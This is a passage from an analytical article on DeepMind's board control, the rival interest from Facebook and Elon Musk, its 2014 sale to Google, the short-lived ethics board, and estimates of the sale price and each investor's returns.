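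| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis | Nosek, David Gammon |
| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn |
| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn, Swanson |

Suleyman was already company secretary in 2011, but that administrative post carried no vote on the board. It is unclear whose side Gammon would have taken. If he had sided with Hassabis, the two could have outvoted Nosek, but that would not have been a founders' majority.

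DeepMind's articles of association might reconcile the statement with the dates. UK law allows a company to give some directors more votes than others. If the articles had given Hassabis three votes in 2011, and Nosek and Gammon one each, he would have won every vote by himself. A casting vote for the chair is more common but would explain less. It breaks ties, so Hassabis could have used it as chair in 2013, when the founders had three of the six seats. It would not have helped him in 2011 if both other directors had opposed him.

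The founders may also have had a right to appoint most of the directors but not used it until December 2011. The articles that DeepMind filed in March 2011 would show whether the founders had that right that year. If the articles don't include it, the spokesperson was probably generalising from the period of about eighteen months when the founders held three of the five seats.

Whatever the board decides, shareholders in a UK company can remove a director with a simple majority of votes and change the articles with three quarters. At the sale, Founders Fund held 27.4 per cent of the shares and the founders held 30.7 per cent between them, so either group could block a change to the articles. Founders Fund and the remaining shareholders together had enough votes to dismiss the founders as directors, but they would have had little to gain, because DeepMind had no product and its value lay mostly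 in researchers who could leave.

### Google, Facebook and Musk

Google may have tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012, according to a January 2014 MrWeb report that cited Forbes. By 2013 Facebook was also interested. Both companies wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, as Thiel had three years earlier, according to The Information, as cited by Pulse, but DeepMind stayed in London.

The New York Times reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not accept their conditions on how the technology could be used. Thiel sat on Facebook's board at the time and his firm was DeepMind's largest shareholder, so he was the investor best placed to steer the company towards Facebook. It went to Google instead, which suggests that the founders chose the buyer. This is not conclusive, because a bigger payout to the founders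 would not necessarily have meant a better price for the investors.

Musk didn't want either company to own DeepMind. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Page thought machines might be the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "specist" for favoring his own species. Business Insider, drawing on the biography, reports that Musk then told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Musk and Nosek tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves.

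The argument may not have prompted the bid. Fortune (2023) follows Isaacson in placing Musk's approach to Hassabis shortly after the party, but the New York Times dates the argument to Musk's birthday in 2015, more than a year after the sale. Musk and Page may well have had the argument more than once. They were still on good terms in 2014, when Page said that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, and Fortune attributes the real break to Musk hiring the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. Musk could also have objected to the sale without a quarrel, since he had invested to keep watch on AI and could no longer do so through DeepMind once it was sold.

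No offer price is known for the bid, and Isaacson gives no detailed reason why it failed. Money was an obvious difficulty, because most of Musk's fortune was in Tesla and SpaceX shares and he needed backers. Google's revenue was $15.4 billion in the first quarter of 2014, so the highest reported price for DeepMind equalled less than four days of revenue. Google could also offer Hassabis its data centres, and Musk had nothing comparable.

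Nosek also had conflicting interests. As a DeepMind director he had a duty to the company, and as a partner in Founders Fund he had an interest in a high price, but as a buyer he would have wanted a low one. He was the investor closest to Hassabis and had been on the board longer than anyone except Hassabis. If even he could not stop Google from buying DeepMind, the other investors had little chance of doing so.

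### Did a shortage of money force the sale?

Founders Fund's last-minute refusal to lead Series C gives some support to the claim that investors forced DeepMind to sell by withholding money they had promised. But the company was not running out of money. Its accounts show £32.0 million in cash at the end of 2013, less than four weeks before the sale, and total losses of £8.9 million since it was founded. Even if it had lost £8.9 million every year from then on, the cash would have lasted another three and a half years.

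An investor may still have agreed to buy more shares later and then backed out. In that case DeepMind would never have issued the shares, so they would not appear in the accounts. The accounts do show that DeepMind did not have to sell in January 2014 to pay its bills.

Whether £32 million was enough depends on Hassabis's plans. He wanted much more computing power, and that sum would not have bought anything like Google's data centres. Staff were also expensive. DeepMind lost £54.3 million in 2015, its second year under Google, and £44.3 million of that went on payroll and related costs, according to Pulse. The cash from 2013 would have covered about seven months of losses at that rate.

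A company planning to grow that fast would soon have had to ask its investors for a much larger round, and its biggest shareholder had just declined to lead a smaller one. The investors' reluctance could therefore have contributed to the sale even if they had paid everything they owed.

The cash balance is also evidence about the uncertain price of the Series C shares. Shareholders had bought £41.4 million of shares by the end of 2013. Subtracting the losses leaves £32.5 million, almost exactly the cash that DeepMind held. So DeepMind had very probably been paid for nearly all its shares, including those it issued to the founders in December. If the Series C price was $9.90, the founders must have paid about £8.5 million in cash that month. It is more plausible that they paid almost nothing and that the Series C investors had paid £9.90 a share. In that case Musk invested £5 million, not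 $5 million.

### The ethics board

The founders seem to have secured the ethics board. According to the New York Times, they set two conditions before agreeing to sell: Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI the company built. The magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the two companies had put the arrangement into a legal agreement, which gave the board control of any such system.

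There is less evidence that the investors contributed. Tallinn was a director when DeepMind negotiated the sale and would certainly have favored such a board, but he doesn't claim credit for it in his interviews with Manifold. Musk's part is better documented. In Isaacson's version, Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member. Musk had just sold his shares, so he presumably got the seat because of his friendship with Page and his public warnings about AI, not because of his 3.1 per cent stake in DeepMind.

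The board achieved little. It met at SpaceX in August 2015 and, according to the New York Times, never met again. Musk helped launch OpenAI that December. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* describes DeepMind's efforts to create independent oversight as slow.

By then the investors had no formal way to insist on another meeting. Nosek, Tallinn and Swanson had left DeepMind's board on 24 January 2014, along with the founders, and two Google executives and a London solicitor had replaced them. Hassabis continued to run the laboratory but no longer had a vote on the board of the company that owned it. Oversight of the technology now depended on the agreement with Google and on Google's willingness to honor it.

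### What Google paid

Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 but not the price. MrWeb reported a price between $400 million and $500 million at the time. Silicon UK later reported $500 million and Pulse $600 million. The highest figure, $650 million, appears in the New York Times and in Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, which the venture capital firm published when he joined.

Confusion between pounds and dollars may explain part of the range. City A.M. put the price at £400 million, or about $660 million, so the lowest dollar figure could be that number with the wrong currency sign, and the highest could be its conversion into dollars. The higher figure has somewhat better support because it came from Greylock, the new employer of Suleyman, who knew the price. But Greylock was announcing him as a new partner, which gave it a reason to prefer the larger number. The calculations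 below therefore use both ends of the range.

Dividing the price by the 16,406,358 issued shares gives $24.38 a share at $400 million and $39.62 at $650 million. To compare these with prices in pounds, the calculations use a January 2014 exchange rate of $1.65 to the pound. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Revenues Up 19 Per Cent, Nest Acquisition Keeps Profit Static* (2014) includes a conversion of Google's revenue that implies a rate of about $1.67 that April, which would change the results by only about 1 per cent.

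The calculations also assume that Google paid the same amount for every share, all at once. Buyers often hold back part of the price, or pay some of it to employees only if they stay. If the reported price included such payments, or money for employees' unexercised options, the investors received less than calculated.

### What the investors received

On these assumptions, the Series A investors did far better than anyone who came later:

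| Round | Price per share | Return multiple at $400m | Return multiple at $650m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | £0.5714 | 26 | 42 |
| Series B | £3.5237 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Series C, if priced in dollars | $9.90 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Series C, if priced in pounds | £9.90 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The later multiples are better than they look because those investors held their shares for much less time. The Series A shares took almost three years to reach their final value, while the Series C investors held theirs for at most ten months.

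Each investor's proceeds depend on how many shares they held. The figures for Horizons are the least certain because its shareholding is an estimate.

| Investor | Share of the company | Proceeds at $400m | Proceeds at $650m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 27.4% | $109m | $178m |
| Horizons Ventures | 5.5% to 8.4% (estimated) | $22m to $33m | $36m to $54m |
| Elon Musk | 3.1% | $12m | $20m |
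| Tomaso Poggio | 1.1% | $4.3m | $6.9m |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 1% | $4m | $6.5m |

Pulse's estimate for Founders Fund, $164 million, falls within this range because it is based on a sale price of $600 million. The shares Founders Fund bought in Series A for £1.41 million brought in 55 per cent of its proceeds, or between $60 million and $98 million. It paid much more for the rest. Over all three rounds it spent between £8.5 million and £15.5 million, so it made between 4 and 13 times its money, before its own fees and expenses.

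The timing of an investment greatly affected its return. If Poggio kept all his shares, he received about as much as Tallinn, but he had paid £100,000 and Tallinn at least £0.6 million. Tallinn therefore missed out on a good deal of profit by staying out of Series A, although making money was not his stated purpose.

Musk made a profit of between $7 million and $15 million if he invested $5 million, or between about $5 million and $12 million if he invested £5 million. Either amount would have paid for only a small fraction of DeepMind, so selling his shares did little to help him compete with Google.

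The investors would have received more if DeepMind had not issued new shares to the founders in December 2013. Those shares made up 14.7 per cent of the company at the sale and were worth between $59 million and $96 million. Without them, Founders Fund would have received between $19 million and $31 million more from the same total price. Such an issue usually needs the approval of three quarters of the votes, so Founders Fund could have blocked it if it already had its full holding. It probably agreed because Google was paying for a team, and the founders might not have stayed if the sale had left them with about a fifth of the company.
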